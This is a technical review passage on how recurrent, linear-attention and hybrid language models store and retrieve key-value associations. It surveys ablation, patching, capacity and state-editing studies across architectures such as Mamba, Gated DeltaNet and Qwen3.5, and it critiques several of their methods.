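The correct next token is 4. To produce it, a model has to store the pair, keep it intact while it stores others, and read it back with a matching query. The pairs are random, so the model cannot have memorised the answer during training. In this task, "key" and "value" also refer to tokens in the prompt, so this section calls those tokens key tokens and value tokens to distinguish them from the key and value vectors that a layer computes.

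### Two ways to connect a key token with its value token

A recurrent layer computes a write's key and value vectors at the same position. If the position of 4 holds no information about earlier tokens, the layer stores 4 under a key that also comes from 4, and a later D does not match that key. Information about D has to reach the position of 4, or a later one, before the layer can store the pair.

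One solution is induction, which combines each token with its predecessor. In a transformer, a head in one layer copies information about D to the position of 4. A head in a later layer then uses the final D to find that position and copy the 4, as *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes. A recurrent layer can do the second step by writing 4 under the address for D and reading it with the query from the final D.

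In the other solution, which researchers call direct retrieval, the association between D and 4 appears in the residual stream only at the final D, where a single layer delivers the answer. The term describes what researchers see between layers, not how that layer finds the pair.

### Where each architecture forms the association

In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) looked for these two solutions in seven architectures. They tested a transformer, Mamba, DeltaNet, Hyena, H3, BaseConv and Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention. They trained small two-layer models from scratch on prompts with 32 pairs and one query.

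For each trained model, they changed the key token in the list, for example by replacing the first D with another letter, so that the model could no longer find the answer. They then restored the original residual vector at one position, just before the second layer, and measured the probability of the correct answer. If restoring the value token's position brings the answer back, the first layer must already have copied the key there, which indicates induction. If restoring the final position works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. If restoring the key token's position works, the second layer retrieves the answer directly.

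The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the widest models.

| Architecture | Original prompt | Key changed | Restored at key token | Restored at value token | Restored at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
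| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based use induction, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieve the answer directly in their first layer. BaseConv and H3 hardly learned the task, so their results provide little evidence about a mechanism. Results from one-layer models are consistent with this division. Mamba reached 96.3 per cent accuracy with one layer, compared with 91.3 per cent with two, but the transformer and Based failed without a second layer.

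### What happens inside Mamba's layer

Arora and colleagues then retrained Mamba with convolutions shorter than the usual four tokens. Mamba still learned the task with a two-token convolution, but failed with a one-token convolution or none.

They also restored the output of the convolution inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that could do the task to some extent, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key token to the next key token. In the prompt above, information about both D and 4 is therefore available at F, where the state can store the pair. In the remaining model, the second layer's convolution moved the information to the value token, as in ordinary induction.

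Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba performs induction after all, because it first forms the association and then retrieves it. Both steps happen within one layer, so the interventions between layers did not detect the first. The researchers did not examine the inside of DeltaNet's layer in the same way, so DeltaNet could also be using a similar process.

Models with equal accuracy can therefore use different mechanisms. Removing information about D from the residual stream at the position of 4, between the two layers, would ruin the transformer's answer but leave most of these Mamba models unaffected. The models may also fail on different texts, because a convolution over four tokens, unlike an attention head, cannot connect a key token to a value token ten positions later.

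The researchers created Associative Treecall to test pairs at varying distances. A random grammar generates tree-shaped texts, and the model has to name the parent of a given symbol. The number of tokens between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model cannot find the parent by using a fixed offset. The transformer, Based and BaseConv mostly used induction, and the other architectures used direct retrieval. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width.

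Without a convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4 per cent on this task, slightly above Based's 92.2 per cent. But the answer now came back mainly when the researchers restored activations at the value token's position, so Mamba had learned induction across two layers. The same architecture can evidently use different mechanisms on different tasks.

Some of the scores on this task reflect memorisation, because the grammar makes certain parents more likely than others. When the researchers kept a fifth of the possible question-and-answer combinations out of training, the widest transformer scored 95.6 per cent on combinations it had seen and 68.1 per cent on those it had not. Most architectures used the same mechanism for both kinds.

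### Interference and the number of pairs that fit

A model that forms the pairs correctly can still lose them to interference, the mixing of values whose keys overlap. A head with d key dimensions has only d directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. The probability that the inner product of two random directions exceeds ε in size is at most 2e^(−ε²d/2). N random keys form about N²/2 pairs, so fewer than one pair is expected to exceed ε if N is below e^(ε²d/4). If overlaps of up to ε = 0.5 are acceptable, N can be about 3,000 in 128 dimensions and almost 9 million in 256.

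Many small overlaps can add up to a large error. In plain linear attention, each unwanted value enters a reading with a typical weight of 1/√d, or about 0.09 in 128 dimensions. These weights have random signs, so the unwanted values from N pairs add up to a vector about √(N/d) times as long as a single value. With 3,000 pairs, this error is almost five times as long as the correct value.

The model may still choose the right token, because it only has to find which candidate value matches the reading best. Suppose that the value vectors are also random directions of length one, and let M be the number of entries in the state. The right candidate then scores about 1, and a wrong one scores about 0 with a typical error of √(N/M). Among V candidates, the largest error is about √(2 ln V) times the typical one. It reaches 1, where mistakes become common, at

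N ≈ M / (2 ln V)

For a state of 128 by 128 and 4,096 possible values, this gives about 985 pairs. By this rough estimate, capacity grows in proportion to the number of entries in the state and falls only slowly as the number of possible values grows.

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, found this pattern in trained models. Plain linear attention recalled about M/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them values, and about M/36 with 32,768 tokens. The estimate gives M/17 and M/19, which is about twice the measured capacity, but it predicts the effect of vocabulary size well. Changing the number of parameters or heads affected recall much less than changing the state size.

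The delta rule can reduce interference because it corrects the value at each key it writes to. With 4,096 pairs in one text, a single DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 and a plain linear attention layer recalled 3,018. But each correction also disturbs earlier values at overlapping keys. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) gives an example of three retrievals where plain linear attention gets two wrong, and Gated DeltaNet gets at least one wrong even with the best possible gates.

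### The roles of convolution, erase and decay

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part of a layer at a time to find which part improves recall, because comparisons between whole architectures cannot show this. They present the results as preliminary. All their one-layer models had 1,024 numbers in the state and about 29,000 parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for lists of 32 pairs, averaged over at least ten training runs. Guessing a random value from the list would score about 7 per cent.

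| Layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 51.8 | 98.3 |
| RWKV-7 | 65.3 | 99.2 |
| RWKV-7 trained without its erase | 39.0 | 95.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1 | 59.2 |

The convolution makes the largest difference, although it adds nothing to the recurrent state. Erasing improves recall by 26 points without a convolution and by about 3 with one. These lists contain no corrections, so the comparison measures how much erasing helps against interference, not whether it removes outdated facts.

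Decay made no clear difference to the score. Without a convolution, DeltaNet, which has no decay, scored 56.1 per cent, compared with 51.8 for Gated DeltaNet. Individual DeltaNet runs ranged from 9 to 93 per cent. The first three runs had suggested that decay lowered the score by 32 points, but no clear difference remained after 20 runs. The paper's closing discussion still gives the earlier figure.

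To check that the models were using the pairs, Boesch and Wee shuffled the values among the keys and counted how often the models still gave the original answers. The models did so about as often as chance would predict, so they were reading the list.

The size of each effect depends on training. With a better learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, Gated DeltaNet scored 87.0 per cent without a convolution and 99.9 with one, so the convolution's benefit fell from 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 without a convolution never scored above about 17 per cent. The Mamba-2 scores in the table come from the researchers' own implementation, which trains poorly. The official version reached 95.5 per cent with a convolution and a suitable learning rate.

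### When interference prevents learning

In a second task, the models had to remember only four pairs, but distracting tokens separated the pairs from the question. Gated DeltaNet, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all failed, even though each had two layers, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 also had convolutions. In 45 training runs on texts of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, none scored above 2.3 per cent, compared with about 1.9 per cent for chance. A transformer scored 100 per cent every time.

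Boesch and Wee suggest that the distracting tokens overwrite the pairs, and that one answer per text gives the model too little feedback to learn which tokens to ignore. They argue that capacity doesn't explain the failure, because layers of the same kinds could store far more than four pairs. They also rule out decay, because the failure was just as complete in the shortest texts as in the longest.

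They then varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, but always tested at the full distance. Since some training questions came soon after the list, the model could learn the easy cases first. One Gated DeltaNet model that had scored 2.1 per cent under ordinary training scored 100 per cent when trained with varied distances. In the table, a run counts as successful if it scored above 80 per cent.

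| Text length | Distance between pairs and question in training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | Always the full distance, with four questions per text | 1 of 10 |
| 64 tokens | Random, with one question per text | 7 of 10 |
| 256 tokens | Random | 0 of 9 |
| 256 tokens | Increases on a fixed schedule | 4 of 5 |
| 512 tokens | Increases on a fixed schedule | 0 of 6 |
| 512 tokens | Increases only while accuracy stays above 60 per cent | 6 of 6 |

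At 256 tokens, the distracting pairs also reused keys from the list with new values, and the correct answer was the original value. A layer that replaced the value whenever a key reappeared would get this wrong. Boesch and Wee suggest that the first layer records that a key already has a value and the second then leaves that value alone. One-layer models always failed a 64-token version of this test, which fits their explanation, but they did not test the explanation with an intervention.

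The architecture can solve the task, since models trained with the new schedules succeed. It is still unknown whether overwriting caused the original failures, because nobody measured what the failed models stored. A researcher could test this by deleting the writes of the distracting tokens in a failed model. If the answers improved, the model had stored the pairs and then lost them. If they stayed at chance, the model had probably never learned to store or read the pairs.

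### Capacity or training

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, argue that many reported recall failures come from training. In more than 3,000 runs, they tested recall and copying on a finer grid of learning rates than earlier studies had used. Mamba's accuracy was close to zero at most learning rates and close to perfect in a narrow range that an earlier study had missed, while transformers worked across a wide range.

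Okpekpe and Orvieto found that a one-layer Mamba with well-chosen learning rates answered 99 per cent of the questions correctly, and 98 per cent without its convolution. This conflicts with Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba models failed at ordinary recall without a convolution. The experiments differ in that Okpekpe and Orvieto asked several questions per text, which gives the model more feedback, and trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 16. They do not explain how a one-layer model without a convolution connects the two tokens of a pair, given that each write depends on one token alone and later tokens can change it only through decay.

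A one-layer transformer answered 2 per cent of the questions correctly, but 99 per cent when the researchers added a convolution to its keys or values. This supports the view that a convolution can perform the first step of induction, even if Mamba does not always need one.

DeltaNet was about as insensitive to the learning rate as the transformer. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes Mamba and Mamba-2 harder to train because it weakens the training signal that reaches early tokens. Consistent with this, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that layers with decay learned recall more slowly but eventually approached similar capacities.

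Capacity still matters. In the copying task, a Mamba model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 failed completely. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy to 16 per cent, while widening the model to 1,408 instead raised it to 100 per cent with the same total number of parameters as the deeper model. Wider models have larger states in each layer, so this result is consistent with a limit on what one layer can store.

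### How much of the state a model uses

Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, examined whether trained models use the capacity they have. The rank of a state, the number of independent directions it contains, cannot exceed the number of independent keys or values that the model has written. Rank counts even very weak directions, so the researchers use the effective rank:

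er(S) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The singular values σ measure how strongly the state responds to queries in different directions, with σ₁ the largest. A state with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3) has singular values 4 and 3 and an effective rank of 25/16, or about 1.56. Dividing the effective rank by its maximum of 2 gives a utilisation u of about 0.78.

Low utilisation can make reading unreliable. If the correct query points in a weak direction of the state and the actual query has a small error in a strong direction, the state enlarges the error relative to the answer. In the worst case, the relative error grows by a factor of at least 1/√u, where u is the utilisation. At a utilisation of 1 per cent, a 2 per cent error in the query could therefore become an error of at least 20 per cent in the reading.

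The states of trained models often have a low effective rank, which suggests that some of their capacity is unused. To test this, Nazari and Rusch removed half of the key channels from a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and briefly trained it further. This reduced recall much more than general ability. Average accuracy on short tests of general ability fell from 59.4 to 58.0 per cent, while accuracy at finding an item in a 4,000-token text fell from 81.3 to 61.9 per cent.

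A state with a low effective rank can therefore still hold information in its weak directions. For example, a state with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has an effective rank of about 2, but all 100 directions can hold information. When the researchers halved the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, it still found every item, possibly because its attention layers retrieved them.

### From small models to language models

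Two studies of trained Mamba language models found a shift similar to the one Arora and colleagues saw in small ones. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that convolutions merge neighbouring tokens before the state stores them, one position later than in a transformer. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) found that the convolution in layer 39 moved names one position forward. Both results concern Mamba, so they do not establish how Gated DeltaNet forms associations in a language model.

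The relation between state size and capacity also holds for larger states. Lindqvist and Orvieto used their small models to predict that one layer with the state size of a 340-million-parameter language model could recall about 3,600 pairs, close to the 3,442 that DeltaNet recalled. But they had trained that layer specifically for recall, and ordinary language training develops the ability less reliably, perhaps because it rarely rewards recall. By their count, only 1.7 per cent of tokens in web text complete a rare pair of tokens that appeared earlier in the same passage.

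Among language models trained at this size, the recurrent models predicted these tokens worse than a transformer did, and other tokens about equally well. The gap was largest when a rare token reappeared at least 512 tokens later, after the same preceding token. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context. This closed the long-distance gap between the recurrent models and a transformer trained the standard way, but made the recurrent models' general predictions slightly worse.

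Boesch and Wee's training schedules have had more limited success in larger models. In a companion paper, they converted transformers into recurrent models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, then trained these using a schedule that depends on accuracy. All three runs succeeded at the smaller size and two of three at the larger. But every successful model's accuracy fell to chance when the pairs used tokens outside the range it was trained on, so none had learned a general method of recall.

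## Hybrid models: what the recurrent layers carry and what attention carries

If a researcher edits a recurrent state in a hybrid model and the answer stays the same, the model may not use that state, or the attention layers may have supplied the same information from their key-value caches. This redundancy complicates every test described so far.

### What an edit without effect can mean

Suppose a prompt gives a door code and asks for it much later. A researcher can remove the code from the recurrent states, the caches or both, and then restore one of the two. The outcome depends on how the model finds the code.

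| How the model finds the code | Remove it from the states | Remove it from the caches | Remove it from both, then restore the caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through the states | Answer lost | Answer kept | Answer still lost |
| Only through the caches | Answer kept | Answer lost | Answer returns |
| Through either one | Answer kept | Answer kept | Answer returns |
| Only with both | Answer lost | Answer lost | Answer still lost |

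Editing only the states cannot distinguish the second case from the third. The state lens on Nemotron has the same ambiguity because it does not cover the caches.

The recurrent layers also affect what attention carries. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, three recurrent layers come before the first attention layer, and attention layers compute their keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the recurrent layers' output. A cache entry can therefore hold information that a recurrent layer brought from an earlier token. Editing a recurrent state early in the text also changes later cache entries, but editing it at the last token leaves all earlier entries unchanged. For example, a Paris state inserted at the end of a sentence about Rome competes with cache entries that still contain Rome.

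Later layers can also compensate for an edit. Suppose a state normally adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer, and a later attention head adds an extra 1.5 when that contribution is missing. Deleting the contribution then lowers the logit by only 0.5. To measure the full 2, the researcher has to hold the later head's output at its original value.

### Heads that gather and heads that aggregate

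*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced retrieval from the prompt to two kinds of heads. In a list with entries such as "scallops:84", a gather head collects information about each entry at the entry's last token, often a line break. At the end of the prompt, an aggregate head in a later layer reads from these last tokens and gives the most weight to the one whose entry matches the question.

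The researchers first located such heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. They removed its layers one by one from the end and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. They also used knowledge tests that compare the probabilities of full answers, which don't require the model to find the right letter in the prompt. The knowledge scores fell gradually, while the MMLU score held steady until they removed one particular layer.

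Bick and colleagues then took the smallest version that still did well on MMLU and tested the heads in its last two layers. With one head left in each of those layers, the model scored 66.3 per cent on MMLU. Removing either head lowered this to 24 to 26 per cent, while the model's knowledge score stayed at about 39 per cent in all these tests. In the full model, removing the gather head lowered accuracy on lists of 20 pairs from 85.6 to 76 per cent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 per cent.

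Models with only Mamba layers use the same two steps, but they need more aggregate heads, and their heads spread their weights over neighbouring tokens. Bick and colleagues expected aggregation in a hybrid to happen in the attention layers, and tested this in Zamba2-7B, which consists mostly of Mamba-2 layers. They chose nine attention heads that were important for MMLU and set the last row of each head's attention matrix to zero. This stopped the last token, but not earlier ones, from reading anything through those heads. They left the Mamba-2 layers unchanged. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, but knowledge scores stayed at about 70 per cent.

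The recurrent layers evidently could not supply most of the missing answers, so they and the attention layers are not fully redundant on this task. But the researchers did not remove any recurrent heads from Zamba2, so the test does not show whether the model also needs its recurrent states. They had also picked the nine heads for their effect on MMLU. In a second experiment, they ranked attention heads on a separate key-value retrieval task and disabled them in that order. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SWDE tests the extraction of facts from web pages.

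| Attention heads disabled in Zamba2-7B | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 70.6 |
| 10 | 63.0 | 40.1 | 80.0 | 68.7 |
| 30 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 43.7 | 67.3 |
| 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 66.5 |

Removing 60 heads in this order lowered the MMLU score about as much as removing the nine heads chosen for MMLU. The general pattern was still the same, as scores fell far more on the tests that require retrieval than on the knowledge tests.

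### Retrieval with attention switched off

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, asked whether recurrent layers can take over when attention fails. They hid a short piece of information in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated text and asked three hybrid models, RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, to find it. When they switched off all attention heads during the answer, every model scored zero. Repeating the text and the question, a method meant to help recurrent models, made no difference. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

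The zero scores alone do not justify that conclusion. As Michalak and Abreu point out, turning attention off gives every later layer inputs unlike those it saw in training. The states might still hold the needle while the damaged model fails to read it. Jamba kept some of its abilities without attention. It lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, but about 42 points on MMLU.

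A narrower edit gives better evidence. In RecurrentGemma-2B, the researchers zeroed only the attention weights on the needle's tokens while the model answered. Accuracy fell from 50.3 to 3.7 per cent, although attention to other tokens still worked and the recurrent layers had processed the needle as usual.

In another condition, the researchers set all attention weights to zero while RecurrentGemma-2B read the prompt, then restored them for the answer. Accuracy rose to 68.8 per cent. During reading, the attention layers could still store keys and values, but only the recurrent layers could move information between positions. The recurrent layers must therefore have gathered any information the task required, and attention then read the result. This finding needs to be replicated because it fits poorly with another in the same paper. When the researchers switched off only some heads, during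 both reading and answering, the same model's accuracy dropped to about 20 per cent. It is hard to see why removing some heads during reading should do more harm than removing all of them.

### Removing whole groups of layers

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each type of layer in turn from two small hybrids. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, recurrent and attention layers alternate, so they skipped whole layers. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks runs Mamba-2 and attention side by side, so they set the output of one or the other to zero. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text, and random guessing scores 0.25.

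| Model | Removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 0.489 | 0.516 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 recurrent layers | 0.250 | 0.268 | 268,337 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 6 attention layers | 0.214 | 0.341 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 0.568 | 0.512 | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All Mamba-2 outputs | 0.224 | 0.265 | 295 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | All attention outputs | 0.228 | 0.369 | 17.7 |

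Both models need both types of layer to work normally. The MMLU scores support no further conclusion, because every removal reduced them to the level of guessing, where more severe damage would not lower them further.

Perplexity has no such floor, and by that measure removing the recurrent layers does more harm than removing the attention layers. But the comparison in Qwen3.5-0.8B is unequal, because it removes three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers, and skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward network. As a control, Borobia and colleagues removed the same numbers of randomly chosen layers. Average accuracy over five tests was 0.199 without 18 random layers and 0.202 without the 18 recurrent layers. It was 0.206 without six random layers and 0.210 without the six attention layers. Accuracy therefore depended on how many layers were removed, whatever their type.

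The perplexity control depends heavily on a single layer. Removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, compared with 625 for removing the attention layers. But one of the five random sets included the model's first layer and reached 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. Without that set, removing the attention layers was somewhat worse than removing six random ones. The first layer is recurrent, so it may also account for much of the damage from removing the recurrent group.

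In Falcon-H1, the effect of removing a component also depended on which blocks it was removed from. Removing the Mamba-2 outputs from the first third of the blocks lowered MMLU accuracy to 0.255, while removing them from the last third left it at 0.538. Removing the attention outputs from the same blocks gave 0.278 and 0.553.

Even with good controls, removing a whole group of layers reveals little about what those layers normally do. If the early recurrent layers are missing, the attention layers compute their keys and queries from vectors unlike those they were trained on, so retrieval can fail even if attention normally performs it. Skipping a recurrent layer removes its memory of distant tokens, but also the value that the current token has just written and the convolution that mixes in the nearest tokens. To test memory alone, a researcher could keep the layer and subtract only the distant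 tokens' contributions from its reading. The unrolled sum gives these contributions.

### Which heads need attention

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, looked at single heads instead of whole layers. They worked with Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer, and wanted to know which of its heads could become Gated DeltaNet heads without harming retrieval. Each test prompt contained an answer to retrieve, such as a number, and a second version contained a different one of the same length. The researchers took one head's output from the second version, inserted it into a run on the first, and calculated

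importance = (m_original − m_patched) / (m_original − m_changed)

Here m is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over the answer's tokens with more weight on the early ones. If m is 6 on the original prompt, −6 on the changed prompt and 5.4 after patching, the head's importance is 0.05. The researchers held the outputs of later attention layers at their original values so that other heads could not compensate. They also traced which earlier heads fed the important ones.

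Of the 448 heads, 29 had average importance of at least 0.01 and 407 were below 0.005. The important heads were scattered across layers that also contained many unimportant ones. When Tan and colleagues disabled heads in order of importance, retrieval collapsed after the first few, while disabling random heads harmed it much less.

They then converted three-quarters of the heads to Gated DeltaNet and trained the resulting hybrids in the same way, varying only which heads kept attention. The first two score columns show accuracy at finding a single item in a long text.

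| How the researchers chose the attention heads | 16K–32K tokens | 64K–256K tokens | Hard reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| By importance, across the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
| The same heads in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| At random across the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |

Gated DeltaNet heads could therefore replace most attention heads but, with this amount of training, did not fully replace the important ones. The importance scores come from a model without recurrent layers, so they measure what attention heads did before the conversion, not what the new states store. The same method could work on a trained hybrid. A researcher would edit a recurrent state while holding the later attention outputs fixed, so that the caches could not hide or pass on the effect.

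Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted a model in a similar way but kept far fewer attention heads. They replaced heads of Llama-3.2-1B with a variant of Mamba-2 and trained the result to imitate the original. With no attention heads, the new model matched the original on knowledge tests but scored 13.2 per cent on key-value retrieval, compared with 99.3 for the original. With ten of the 512 attention heads, it scored 99.0. Because the model was trained after the heads were replaced, its remaining parts had time to adapt, which they don't have in a sudden ablation.

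Once those few heads handled retrieval, the researchers could cut the state dimension of the recurrent heads from 64 to 8 with limited loss. They suggest that large states in purely recurrent models often make up for the lack of attention. If so, a hybrid may store different things in its states than a purely recurrent model, and findings from Mamba may not apply to hybrids even when the update rule is the same.

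### Passing the memory to another model

A coarser test moves all of a model's memory at once. In *LatentPort* (2026), Villani let Qwen3.5-4B read 4,096 tokens, then installed its memory in Qwen3.5-9B, which continued the text without having read it. The larger model has wider residual vectors (4,096 numbers instead of 2,560), but both models have 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers, and their recurrent states and attention caches have the same shapes. The memory for 4,096 tokens takes up about 186 megabytes, with 134 in the caches, 50 in the recurrent matrices, and the rest in the recent inputs to the short convolutions.

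Villani translated the cached keys and values with linear maps fitted on other texts, and transferred the recurrent matrices and convolution inputs together, either through fitted maps or by copying them unchanged. The 9B model then received the next real token and predicted the 64 tokens after it. It received the correct token after each prediction, so its errors could not build up. The score is the average loss, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The last column shows how much of the benefit of reading the text each transfer recovered.

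| Memory given to the 9B model, 64 books | Loss | Benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.246 | 0% |
| Translated caches | 3.115 | 12% |
| Translated caches and translated recurrent memory | 2.368 | 81% |
| Translated caches and copied recurrent memory | 2.291 | 88% |
| Its own memory, from reading the text | 2.161 | 100% |

Adding the translated recurrent memory lowered the loss by 0.747 and improved the predictions for all 64 books. Restoring the caches alone recovered little, so the model relied either on its recurrent memory or on both the memory and the caches. A run with only the recurrent memory would help show which, but Villani does not report one.

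The 12 per cent figure probably understates what the caches contain. If the 9B model starts with empty states, its residual vectors at the new tokens differ from normal, so its attention layers may compute queries that fail to match the stored keys. The 0.747 therefore measures what recurrent memory adds to existing caches, not its share of all stored information. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the recurrent matrices from that of the convolution inputs, although these inputs cover only the last few tokens.

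In a second experiment on 64 web documents, Villani copied the recurrent memory, translated the caches and added a small trained correction. The 9B model's loss was 1.989, compared with 2.042 for the 4B model that had read the text and 1.913 for a 9B model that had read it. With memory from the wrong document, the loss was 3.178, worse than the 2.842 with no memory at all, so the transferred memory evidently contained information about the specific document. But Villani swapped the caches and the recurrent memory together in this control, so the result does not show whether that information was in the caches, the recurrent memory or both.

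Copying worked better than translating, even though the translated matrices were closer to the 9B model's own, with a relative error of 0.50 on validation texts against 0.67 for the copies. In a test that varied each component separately, translating the recurrent matrices raised the loss by 0.028. The similarity between two states' entries therefore poorly predicts whether a model can use one state in place of the other. What the model's queries return from the state matters more, and the success of copying suggests that the two models partly share their key and value directions. Villani suggests that similar training could explain this, but tested only one pair of models and one direction of transfer.

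### Where the findings agree and conflict

Villani's study and that of Michalak and Abreu measured different abilities, so their results are compatible even though recurrent memory brought most of the improvement in one and seemed to contribute nothing in the other. Continuing a book mostly requires a general sense of its subject, style and recent events, while finding a needle requires one exact detail. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that few tokens in web text depend on recalling a rare pair, so average loss is a poor measure of exact recall.

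Falcon-H1 follows the same division. Without attention, its perplexity roughly tripled while its MMLU score fell to chance, and Bick and colleagues show that MMLU depends heavily on finding the right letter in the prompt. In the tested hybrids, exact retrieval depends on attention at the moment of answering, and recurrent layers matter more for ordinary prediction. The evidence about retrieval is stronger because it includes edits to a few heads and to the attention on particular tokens. The evidence about prediction comes from removing or transferring large parts of a model at once.

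The studies disagree more about redundancy. Borobia and colleagues found that removing six random layers multiplied perplexity by about 5,400 on average in Qwen3.5-0.8B and by about 641,000 in a transformer of similar size. They suggest that the remaining type of layer partly compensates in the hybrid. Michalak and Abreu found no compensation in retrieval. Both findings could hold if a hybrid has spare capacity for general prediction but none for exact recall. However, the Qwen3.5-0.8B average comes mostly from the one set of removed layers that included the model's first layer, so it is weak evidence either way.

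It is also uncertain how far the division applies to models that can erase. The recurrent layers in Zamba2, RecurrentGemma and Jamba don't use the delta rule. That rule improves recall in small models, so a Gated DeltaNet hybrid might leave more retrieval to its states. But Nazari and Rusch found that Qwen3.5-9B still retrieved every item with half-sized states, which suggests otherwise unless half of each state was enough. A researcher could test such a model directly by blocking attention to the tokens that state a fact while the model answers, deleting those tokens' writes from the states, or doing both, and then comparing the results.

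## Changing the output by editing the state

If researchers understand how a layer stores and reads information, they should be able to design an edit to its state and predict how the model's output will change. Recent attempts range from a formula for the change in a single word's logit to scaling factors found by trial and error.

### A formula for the change in a logit

Young derived a formula for how an edit to one Gated DeltaNet head changes the logit of a given word. With the keys on the rows of the state throughout, the edit adds

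E = ε p cᵀ

where p is the address, c is the content and ε is the strength. Young's atoms have this form, and so do the model's own writes.

Young leaves out later erases, so the edit changes only by shrinking as the state decays. If g is the product of all the decay factors since the edit, the state still contains ε g p cᵀ, and reading the state with a later query q adds ε g (p·q) c to the output.

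Two more quantities connect this reading to a word. The matrix W is the head's share of the layer's output projection, which turns the 128 numbers of a reading into the 1,024 numbers of the residual stream in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The vector e is the word's output embedding, and its inner product with the final residual vector gives the word's logit. If the rest of the model passed the change on unaltered, the logit would change by

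Δ logit ≈ ε · g · (p·q) · (Wc·e)

The effect therefore depends on the strength of the edit, the fraction that survives, how well its address matches the later query, and how well its content matches the word. For example, an edit of strength 2 that passes through ten tokens with a = 0.95 keeps about 60 per cent of its size. If the match with the query is 0.5 and the match with the word is 1.5, the word's logit rises by about 0.9. This makes the word about 2.5 times as likely relative to words whose logits stay the same.

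The published version multiplies the content directly by the output embedding, even though their lengths differ (128 and 1,024 numbers). It includes W only when choosing directions for later edits.

Both versions leave out the layer's output gate, the normalisation after the read and all later layers. The erase is easier to include, because a researcher can multiply the edit by each token's full update matrix to get the exact change in the reading. Any remaining error would then come from the path between the reading and the logits.

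### How well the formula predicts

Young compared predicted and measured changes in logits using R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. Young tested 50 atoms at four strengths, each on 500 prompts. The median R² was 0.98, and all 200 combinations of atom and strength scored above 0.95.

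According to the paper's main text, the formula achieves this with no fitted parameters. But Young used least squares to fit a number for each combination of prompt, atom and word, according to the appendix. This number replaces g and also absorbs the effects of the later layers.

If a separate number is fitted for each combination of 500 prompts, 50 atoms and 64 words, there would be 1.6 million fitted numbers for 6.4 million measurements, or one for every four. A high R² would show little more than that doubling an edit roughly doubles its effect. But the same appendix also says that the number does not depend on the word. If so, one number would have to fit all 64 words, and a high R² would be better evidence for the formula. Even with the fit, R² fell to about 0.05 for the word at rank 50, so the formula describes only the top-ranked words well.

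A second experiment tests the formula's predictions better. For each target word, Young used the formula to choose the content that should raise the word's logit most (Wᵀe scaled to length one) and wrote it into the state at a single position. The logit moved in the predicted direction in 84.6 per cent of 2,000 trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

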